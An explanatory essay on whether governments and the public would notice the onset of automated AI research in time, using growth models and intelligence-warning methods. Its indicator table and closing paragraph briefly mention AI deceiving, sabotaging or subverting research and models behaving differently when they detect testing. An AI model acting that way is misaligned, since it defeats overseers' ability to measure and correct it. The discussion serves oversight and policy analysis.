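# Would anyone notice the onset of automated AI research in time?

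## The assumption that everyone would see it

AI R&D automation is the transfer of any share of AI research and engineering tasks from people to AI systems. It started with engineers pasting short snippets of code from chatbots into their own files. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them. The most extreme form of automation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same in turn, with little or no human work. The onset comes somewhere between these early and extreme stages, when AI's contribution to AI research begins to make progress accelerate, though researchers disagree about how to define that point.

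Many people assume the world would notice the onset of automated AI research, and any plan to regulate or slow AI "when the time comes" depends on this. Some well-placed people doubt it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that substantial automation could occur "without external visibility". Their co-authors include the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a closed-door workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the automation of AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

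### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems that any company can make, and companies build these models in a repeating cycle. Researchers begin with an idea, such as a new training method or a better way to filter data, and engineers turn it into code. The team then tests the idea in experiments, usually on small models because a full-sized trial would use too much computing power, or "compute". Ideas that work go into a training run, in which a very large number of chips adjust the model's internal numbers. One run can take three months or more. Finally, the team evaluates what the model can do and where it misbehaves, and uses the results to develop the next round of ideas.

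AI has entered all of these steps, but it has gone furthest in coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

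Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it is weak evidence of how much faster real training has become. Comparing models on the same task is more informative.

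The evidence on training runs is mostly anecdotal. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. That work would normally take two or three days. Scribner (2026) reported in *What "RSI" means* that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with people directing the experiments. In evaluation, language models now grade other models' output at a scale no human staff could match. Toner and colleagues also found this practice in the filtering of training data and in safety training.

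Choosing ideas is still the most human part of AI research. People set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to *Technical primer*, an introduction to how AI builds AI that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026. Anthropic has tried to measure how long that will last. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and showed its models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's step 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had made a mistake. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's step was already strong, the judge preferred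 the models' step only about 20 percent of the time.

Anthropic also has a broader measure, which Chan and colleagues cite. The company estimates that AI completed 1 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August.

### Why this could feed on itself

As AI gets better at research, it can do more of the work of building its successor, which may then be a better researcher. AISI calls this a potential feedback loop. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the consequence an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out the steps implicit in Good's idea: one AI system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on.

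Chan and colleagues divide the loop into two halves. In the first half, better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, because a company can run many copies of a system at once. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. In the second half, this workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. Better software can go back into the research almost immediately, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first. Earlier technologies had such loops too, since good chips help engineers design better ones, but AI may differ in how much of the work the product itself takes over.

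Several factors work against this acceleration. Easy discoveries run out, and the compute for experiments and the data for training are limited. Some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take time however clever their designers are. Anthropic has already hit one of these limits, as Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck. Ord therefore defines intelligence explosions to include cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple or where the gains soon fade. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

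Some participants at the Georgetown workshop saw AI tools as a mundane step, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Observation alone is unlikely to settle whether they are right, because both they and those who disagree can explain contrary evidence in their own terms. Toner and colleagues found that one observer would see a lasting bottleneck where another saw a source of future growth once the problem was fixed.

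### Strategic warning

Strategic warning is notice of a major change, given early enough for decision-makers to prepare for it or prevent it. Intelligence services developed the practice out of fear of surprise attack, especially after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and historians have since studied many such surprises to find out what went wrong. A warning has to be good enough to justify preparation, but it doesn't have to be certain or include a date. The victims of past surprises often had a good deal of evidence beforehand, and a surprise that happens despite such evidence is called a warning failure.

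Such failures are usually divided into four kinds, according to the stage at which they occur. In a collection failure, nobody gathers the evidence. American intelligence missed the preparations for India's 1998 nuclear tests, which Indian teams had hidden from satellites. In an analysis failure, people have the evidence but misunderstand it. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian and Syrian forces mass and judged war unlikely. In a communication failure, a sound judgement does not reach the people who need it. On the morning of Pearl Harbor, Washington sent its last warning to the army in Hawaii by commercial telegraph, and it arrived after the attack had begun. In a response failure, leaders receive a warning but do not act on it in time. Stalin had many reports of a coming German invasion in the spring of 1941 but did not put his forces on full alert until the final hours.

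### The best case for the assumption

There are decent reasons to expect that the onset would be visible. AI progress has so far happened largely in public, and outsiders have already noticed one acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that the research group compiles from many public tests. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration in April 2024. A separate measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI can complete, shows a smaller acceleration in October 2024.

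This is evidence that a speed-up shows in public scores, but it is weaker evidence that the scores would give timely warning, because comparing two-year spans can establish a speed-up only well after it has begun. The cause is also unclear from the scores. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. A speed-up caused by people finding a better training method could look much the same from outside as one caused by AI doing the research.

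Companies also like to advertise, and automated research would impress the investors, customers and staff they compete for. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and Anthropic publishes figures on its own automation. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which presents such figures, starts from the premise that the world cannot currently see inside AI labs. Companies' incentives may also change. Toner and colleagues point out that if automated research becomes a large competitive advantage, a company may keep its best model to itself for longer.

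The most developed argument for visibility is an older one, from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the transition from ordinary to extremely powerful AI. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. In his view, a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, and the economy would grow almost as fast as it would with the better one. He drew a checkable prediction from this, that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

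Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, while world output has lately grown at around 3 percent. If Christiano was right, people could see extreme acceleration coming without access to a laboratory, because it would show in national accounts years ahead. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that Christiano still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, which would come without those years of visible growth.

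The weakest step in the argument is the one from building the lesser system to using it across the economy. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Participants at the Georgetown workshop also disagreed about whether an AI that excels at AI research would be good at much else without further data and practice. If it would not be, the laboratory could change greatly while the economy carried on as usual. Toner and colleagues see an advantage in such a lag, since it might give governments time to respond. But Christiano's warning sign would not appear during the lag, and governments could hardly use the time without knowing they had it.

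Visible effects can also come quickly. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Progress in the model is continuous, but many laws take more than three years to write and put into force.

### Five premises

Set out in full, the belief that the world would notice in time is an argument with five premises:

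1. The onset leaves traces.
2. Someone able to look sees them.
3. That person reads them correctly.
4. The reading reaches those who can act.
5. Enough time remains for action to help.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Perfect records inside a company are of no use if nobody with access looks at them, and an analyst who reads them correctly changes nothing if nobody reads the analyst's memo. Evidence for one premise therefore cannot replace evidence for another. The public scores, for example, support the first two premises but have little bearing on the fourth.

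A chain of five premises is easy to overrate, because each premise can be likely even when the five together are not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a probability of 0.8. If they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. At 0.9 each, it is still only 0.59. Being 80 percent confident in the conclusion would take about 96 percent confidence in each premise.

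This estimate treats the five premises as independent for convenience, and the true probability could be higher or lower. A company that reports openly makes it more likely both that someone sees the traces and that the news spreads. If all five premises always held or failed together, the probability that they all hold would be 0.8. Other premises work against each other. Evidence tends to become clearer as the event approaches, so a correct reading becomes more likely as the remaining time shrinks. Toner and colleagues expect something like this for the hardest research tasks, such as setting a research direction, where there may be little data on AI's progress until shortly before full automation. If each premise had a 0.2 chance of failing and no two ever failed together, one would always fail, and the probability that all five hold would be 0.

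Having many observers makes the assumption more plausible, because only one needs to succeed. Three independent observers, each with a one-in-three chance of carrying a warning all the way through, would together have about a 70 percent chance. But outsiders who all wait for the same company's announcement are not independent, so they are closer to one observer than to three.

Whether the onset is noticed in time also depends on who has to notice it. The easiest condition to meet is that someone notices, since an engineer who watches AI agents finish a month's experiments in a week may need no further evidence. For governments to notice, the information has to leave the company and reach officials who understand it. For the public to notice, it has to spread further still, and the public can usually act only through governments, markets or the press, all of which take time. Suppose that an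 engineer notices in March, a minister in June and most newspaper readers in September, and that the last useful moment to act is in July. Everyone would have noticed, but most people would have noticed too late to act.

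## What counts as the onset

The engineer, the minister and the newspaper reader can notice the same event only if they agree on what it is, and even researchers do not agree. Two METR researchers compared uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" and found little agreement beyond the idea that it involves a feedback loop. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, so that the yearly percentage gain keeps rising, or for AI development with no human involvement. The two researchers and their co-authors stopped using the term in a technical sense.

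Policy work faces the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to write guidance for AI developers, reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. In the initiative's first article, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Sorting configurations helps a regulator decide where to require safeguards, but someone watching for the onset needs a quantity that changes over time and a value of it that counts as the start.

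Four main criteria could define the onset: the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress compared with an earlier period, the point at which progress starts to amplify itself, and the removal of people from the process.

### A share of the work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a way to count how much of the research AI does. Its model is the database that economists use to split about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. That database describes part of a computer researcher's job as "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which is too vague to track. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, down to watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. It rated each one on a scale of six automation levels:

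| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | All the work |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
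| AL5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

An observer using this scale would watch for tasks moving up it, especially from AL3 to AL4, where people stop doing the work and begin supervising it. Anthropic now scores its own research on these levels. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are matters of judgement. No level marks the onset, so the observer would also have to know which tasks AI must take over before progress accelerates. The list of tasks may also go out of date, because AI systems might not need to write each other memos, for example, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

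*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) measures AI's contribution by its value. It says AI agents automate most of a company's research once giving them up would reduce productivity more than laying off half the company's engineers and researchers. This avoids treating sixty unequal tasks as equal, but no company will run the test, so managers would have to guess the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests some measures that a company could take from its records, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital.

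Clymer and colleagues also distinguish automation from rapid improvement. They set a separate threshold for rapid improvement, at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year with help from only a handful of people. A company could pass the automation threshold without ever reaching this one.

### Why the share can rise long before the pace does

Suppose that AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest as it was. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) for the untouched part and s/k for the rest, so:

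overall speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With AI that works ten times as fast as people (k = 10), a ten-month project would go as follows:

| Share of work sped up | Time for the project | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 months | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 2.8 months | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 1.9 months | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 1.1 months | 9.2 times |

Automating the first half of the work adds less to the overall speed than going from 80 to 90 percent automation. Even an AI that did its half instantly would only double the pace. If the automated share rose by ten percentage points every quarter, progress after three quarters would be 37 percent faster, which could easily be mistaken for a good year. After nine quarters it would be more than five times as fast, and the tenth quarter would nearly double it again. Someone tracking the pace would therefore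 see little change for a long time and then a sharp rise, even though the automated share had grown steadily.

The formula overstates how much AI helps at the start, because it assumes that nobody has to check the automated work. It also applies to computing power. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as help worth as much to a company as having its employees work five times faster. That doesn't necessarily make the research five times faster, because the experiments still have to run on the same chips.

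### A multiple of the earlier pace

A second kind of definition is based on how fast the field is moving, regardless of who does the work. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) sets its danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress here includes getting the same ability from less training compute. A company that used to halve its compute needs every 12 months would reach the threshold by halving them every four months, so that after a year it would need an eighth as much compute instead of half.

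Forethought wants a warning before that point and proposes using a doubling in the pace of progress. The warning would be triggered when a company makes three years' worth of progress, at the old pace, within 18 months, and AI is plausibly the reason. The long period makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger it. If AI is very likely the reason, one year's worth of progress within six months would be enough. Companies would measure their progress every two months and use staff surveys and randomized trials to judge how much of it is due to AI.

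If AI works ten times as fast as people, then under the bottleneck formula it must take over about 56 percent of the work to double the overall speed and about 74 percent to triple it. Forethought estimates that a tripling requires more than 75 percent.

Something close to the doubling may already have happened. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Forethought's test is stricter in one respect, because it is meant to exclude gains from training on more chips, which benchmark scores include. The two measures also use different baselines.

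If a company tripled its computing power and changed nothing else, its models would improve faster, and a chart of benchmark scores might look like an onset. Measuring compute savings removes the direct effect of larger training runs. But more chips would also let human researchers run more experiments and find more savings, so software progress would speed up even without any feedback from AI. The definition therefore relies heavily on Forethought's second condition, about the cause, to rule out such cases. Where the cause is unclear, Forethought would still have the company pause while it finds out.

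### When progress amplifies itself

The third definition is the closest to what people fear, and the hardest to observe. It comes from the economics of innovation, where a standard model relates the growth of a technology to the effort spent on it. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, E is the research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases with effort. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

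While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If better software lets each AI researcher run on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Writing E = kA, where k is now a constant of proportion, and putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of the software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and progress accelerates. If the two values are swapped, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.81, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. So I. J. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design better machines does not hold in this model.

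*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar threshold that also covers the period when people still do part of the research. It uses a ratio that resembles an epidemic's reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes. The numerator is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. The denominator is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

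This ratio works well for the company with three times the chips, because in Burtsev's basic model extra computing power or staff speeds everything up without changing the ratio. Progress can therefore be very fast with no self-amplification. When the ratio is just above 1, amplification is so slow that it may be indistinguishable from ordinary acceleration, so the onset in this sense can pass without any visible change.

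Burtsev also shows that an industry can amplify itself even if no single company does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement worth 1 at either of two companies leads to a further improvement worth 0.7 at the same company and 0.4 at its rival, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each company is below the threshold on its own, but together they turn an improvement of 1 into further improvements worth 1.1, so the gains grow. An auditor who measured only the effect within one company would find 0.7 and correctly report that the company was not amplifying itself. Forethought's sign could fail here too, if each company saw its own pace rise and attributed this to its rival's ideas.

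An observer using this definition would have to establish whether each gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger one when staff and chips are held constant. Companies keep increasing both, so a chart of progress can't show this. The observer would need internal data from several development cycles.

### What the models of 2026 say

The best evidence on λ/β comes from the record of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. All are above the threshold of 1, but in two of the three the 90 percent range extends below it. The estimates use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort. They also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips, which would make the ratio too high. But most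 estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make it too low.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 17 months if the central values held and nothing else got in the way. They use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The first doubling of the software takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

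A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, though. It means doubling the researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. The threshold depends only on the ratio, but the speed beyond it depends on the difference between the two exponents, which is even less certain.

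In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as AI systems speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their test, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1: the return to research (λ/β again), the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in AI capability from better algorithms.

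They put the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They take the third quantity to be 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The second then has to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive. They estimate how much a point has actually added from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9 percent more productive per point, whereas 15 percent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

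On these figures, self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, although Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only 4 percent a point, even further below the required 15 percent. But changing one disputed input reverses the conclusion. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that in their formula instead of the threefold figure lowers the requirement to about 7 percent, and then 9 percent is enough.

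Limited computing power could hold the process back whatever the value of λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether compute limits progress depends largely on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Software alone could produce an explosion if the replacement is easy. If it is poor, a fixed stock of chips caps progress however many AI researchers a company runs, unless ideas generate further ideas so strongly that a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves. Attempts to measure which case applies have been inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think the limited data point against a software-only explosion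 if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

Some accelerations would also be short. AI may be good at improving one part of the process but not another, and the neglected part then limits overall progress, as in the bottleneck formula. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. For instance, low-level code that already uses chips at 50 percent efficiency can at best double its output. Burtsev's simulations include a mild case in which the ratio rises a little above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches broadly human-level ability. AI still reaches that level after about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. The inputs are illustrative, but the case shows that an onset could begin and end without ever looking like an explosion, and still have a large effect.

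### Research without people

Chan and colleagues count their 17 months from the moment when AI does all the research, which some people would call the onset. Scribner and Anthropic both define recursive self-improvement as a process that involves no people. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor".

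This definition is easy to explain and gives observers something concrete to look for, namely a new model that no person helped to design, train or approve. But it's a poor warning sign. At 99 percent automation the bottleneck formula gives a ninefold speed-up, so most of the acceleration could come before the last person leaves. A company could also keep one employee to sign off each training run and never meet the definition. Cunningham and colleagues separate AI's ability to do the research from its use because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs after AI could replace them. And if λ/β is below 1, a laboratory without people might still slow down.

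### A stretch of time without a marked start

As of late 2026, whether the onset has happened depends on which of the four definitions is used. By share of work, it is under way, though there is no agreed level that counts as the start. By pace, Anthropic may have come close to the doubling that Forethought proposed as a warning. Self-amplification had probably not begun, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but a different estimate of one input would reverse that conclusion. Full autonomy has not arrived. Two well-informed people could therefore disagree about whether the onset has passed, using the same figures, without either being wrong. Chan and colleagues want governments to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but they say in a note that defining one precisely remains future work.

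It is therefore better to think of the onset as a period in which AI's contribution goes from helpful to dominant. That period could last years if bottlenecks disappear one at a time, but it could also be short. In Chan and colleagues' central case, the pace doubles about nine months after full automation and triples about three months after that. Both changes happen within about a year, less than the 18 months over which Forethought's main warning sign measures progress.

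If the onset is gradual, the assumption that everyone would notice is harder to defend, because there would be no single date on which it happened. Each month would look much like the one before, and people would adjust their sense of what is normal. An engineer whose AI tools improve every few weeks may never have a day that seems different in kind. To notice the onset, people would have to compare the present with a baseline recorded earlier and decide that the difference is large enough to count. Unless someone has set both the baseline and the threshold beforehand, those who would rather not act can always say that the onset hasn't come yet.

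## What makes an indicator informative

Warning analysts fix their baselines and thresholds beforehand by writing an indicator list, a list of the signs they expect to see if the feared development is under way. American intelligence agencies began compiling such lists in about 1948, to watch for evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing for war. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains how to build and use them. Cynthia Grabo, a US government intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook.

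### Choosing the signs in advance

Grabo separates indicators from indications. An indicator is a step that an adversary may take before a war, such as calling up reservists, and an indication is evidence that the adversary is taking that step. Keeping the two apart makes it harder for analysts to decide after the event what a piece of news meant.

Analysts base an indicator list on logic and long precedent, the adversary's military doctrine, and what the adversary did in its last real crisis. Every army has to move supplies before it attacks, for instance, and analysts refined their Soviet lists after watching the preparations for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Anyone writing a list for the onset of automated AI research can also use logic. They have something like doctrine too, because companies publish safety policies that contain thresholds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes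 Anthropic's policy, which refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. But they have no earlier case to learn from, since no laboratory has been through an onset that everyone recognises as one.

Even a major crisis produces only a fraction of the signs on a good list of indicators, and intelligence services detect only a fraction of those. Grabo therefore warns against counting them. Ticking off items, she writes, "has never produced warning, and it never will". She wants analysts to ask how rare each sign is and how often it has appeared in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war. Armies call up some reservists for exercises, but a state hardly ever mobilises the whole nation unless it expects to fight. A few signs as rare as national mobilisation outweigh a long list of signs as common as a partial call-up.

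A sign also deserves more weight when whoever produces it gives up more to do so. A government can easily broadcast threats, but calling up half a million reservists is expensive because it takes them away from their jobs. Similarly, an AI company can easily issue a press release about automated research, which may please investors. Taking chips away from paying customers to run research agents loses revenue, so it is better evidence that managers find the agents useful.

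Military analysts have long argued over whether to judge only an adversary's capability or also its intention. Grabo thinks they have to judge both, starting with capability, because states rarely pay for a large build-up of forces without expecting to use it. In AI research, capability is what the systems could do in a laboratory, which test scores partly measure. The nearest thing to intention is whether the company has handed its research over to those systems.

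Grabo knows of only one wholly reliable sign of an attack, which is immediate access to the enemy's decision or order to launch it. The onset of automated AI research may involve no such decision or order, because a company could reach it by adopting one tool after another.

### How much a sign should change a belief

The quality Grabo looks for is usually called diagnosticity. Richards Heuer made it a step in his method for weighing rival explanations, which he described in articles for use inside the CIA and republished in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works out which items help to choose between the hypotheses. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help, however striking it looks.

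Diagnosticity can be written as a likelihood ratio:

diagnosticity = probability of the sign if the onset has come / probability of the sign if it has not

Bayes' rule then gives the change in belief:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × diagnosticity

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the onset has come, and then hears a company say that AI writes 90 percent of its code. AI can write most of the code long before research speeds up, so suppose the probability of hearing this is 0.95 if the onset has come and 0.8 if it has not. In 1,000 such situations, the onset would have come in 100, and the observer would hear the announcement in 95 of those. The observer would also hear it in 720 of the 900 situations where the onset had not come. The onset would therefore have come in 95 of the 815 situations with an announcement, so hearing it should raise the observer's estimate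 from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

The second sign is that an audit finds the pace of progress has doubled with computing power held constant. Suppose the probability of this finding is 0.6 if the onset has come and 0.1 if it has not. Then 60 of the 100 real cases produce the sign, and so do 90 of the 900 others. The estimate rises to 60 out of 150, or 40 percent.

The audit is far better evidence of onset than the announcement, even though it misses four onsets in ten and the announcement accompanies nearly all of them. This is because the audit's finding is rare when there has been no onset. Its likelihood ratio is 6, against 1.19 for the announcement. It would take more than ten independent signs as weak as the announcement to change an observer's estimate as much as one such audit finding.

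The absence of a sign is also evidence, but the ranking is reversed. The estimate would fall to about 3 percent if the company did not make the announcement, but only to about 5 percent if an audit found no doubling. Common signs are thus better for ruling out the onset than for establishing it.

The absence of an indicator is evidence only if somebody has looked for it. Grabo insists on distinguishing a negative indication, an expected step that the adversary has not taken, from a lack of information. A field report of no mobilisation means little unless it lists the depots the collector visited. Likewise, if nobody has carried out the audit, the estimate stays at 10 percent.

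Two people who accept the audit's finding and agree on the likelihoods can still disagree after applying Bayes' rule, because they may have started with different probabilities. Someone who began at 1 percent would move to about 6 percent, and someone who began at 50 percent would move to 86 percent. The likelihoods also depend on what counts as the onset. The announcement about code is much closer to direct evidence for someone who defines the onset by AI's share of the work. The hardest likelihood to estimate is usually the chance of seeing the sign when the onset has not happened, because that requires thinking of everything else that could produce the sign.

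### Several signs from one source

If a second audit also found a doubling, and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, the observer would multiply the odds by 6 again and reach 80 percent. But if both auditors worked from the same company logs, the second would nearly always agree with the first, whether or not the first was right. If the chance of agreement were 0.95 with an onset and 0.9 without one, the second audit would raise the estimate only from 40 percent to 41.

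In every crisis, Grabo saw analysts struggle to read a flood of situation reports that repeated two-day-old information. One engineer's estimate can similarly be repeated in a company report, a newspaper article and a minister's briefing. Overlap is harder to spot between a company's staff survey, its code statistics and its announcement of record productivity. These look like three separate measurements, but the same enthusiasm or wish to impress investors could inflate all of them. A useful check is to look for a single mistake or motive that would make several signs wrong together.

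### Signs that come early and signs that come late

A leading indicator appears before the event and a lagging indicator appears after it. Leading indicators leave time to act, but they are usually less reliable because early signs fit many possible futures. Lagging indicators are clearer because more has already happened.

Analysts once sorted their lists into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs to estimate how much time remained. They gave this up because the same step could come at very different times before the event. A leading indicator can suggest that something is coming, but rarely when. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for over three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army completed all its preparations in a few days.

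News of a sign can also arrive late. Grabo advises filing every item under the date it happened, not the date the report arrived. A benchmark result published in June may describe a model that a company has been using since February, and an observer who dates the model to June will underestimate how far the company has progressed.

### Fourteen ways to measure automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, comes closest to a list of indicators for the onset of automated AI research. It proposes 14 metrics in four groups, treating capability tests as leading indicators and describing many of the other metrics as lagging, though classifying each one takes some judgement.

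| Group | What the metric tracks | Timing | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks | Leads | Companies, outside testers |
| Experiments | People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Leads | Whoever runs the trial |
| Experiments | Share of staged sabotage that a company's checks catch | Leads | Company |
| Experiments | AI's tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Leads | Companies, outside testers |
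| Experiments | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Lags | Companies; outsiders can estimate |
| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and time saved | Current | Company |
| Surveys | AI's part in major decisions | Current | Company |
| Operations | How researchers divide their time | Current | Company |
| Operations | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Lags | Company |
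| Operations | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Lags | Company |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Lags | Company; partly public |
| Organisation | Division of compute among activities | Current | Company; outsiders can estimate |
| Organisation | Compute as a share of research spending | Lags | Company |
| Organisation | What AI may do without human approval | Leads | Company |

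Four of these, on staged sabotage, misbehaviour, defects and subversion, concern people's control over the research. They matter for safety but are weak evidence about whether progress is accelerating.

Among the experiments, scores on research tasks are an early indicator because AI must be able to do the work before it can take it over. But the scores are easy to inflate, since test questions taken from public websites can end up in a model's training data, and a company can publish its good results and leave out the weak ones. Most of the tests also cover software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams are more informative because they can show when people no longer improve the result, which means the task is ready for automation. However, these trials need expensive experts, and the results depend on which experts and tasks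 the organiser picks. Tests for misbehaviour can mislead because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

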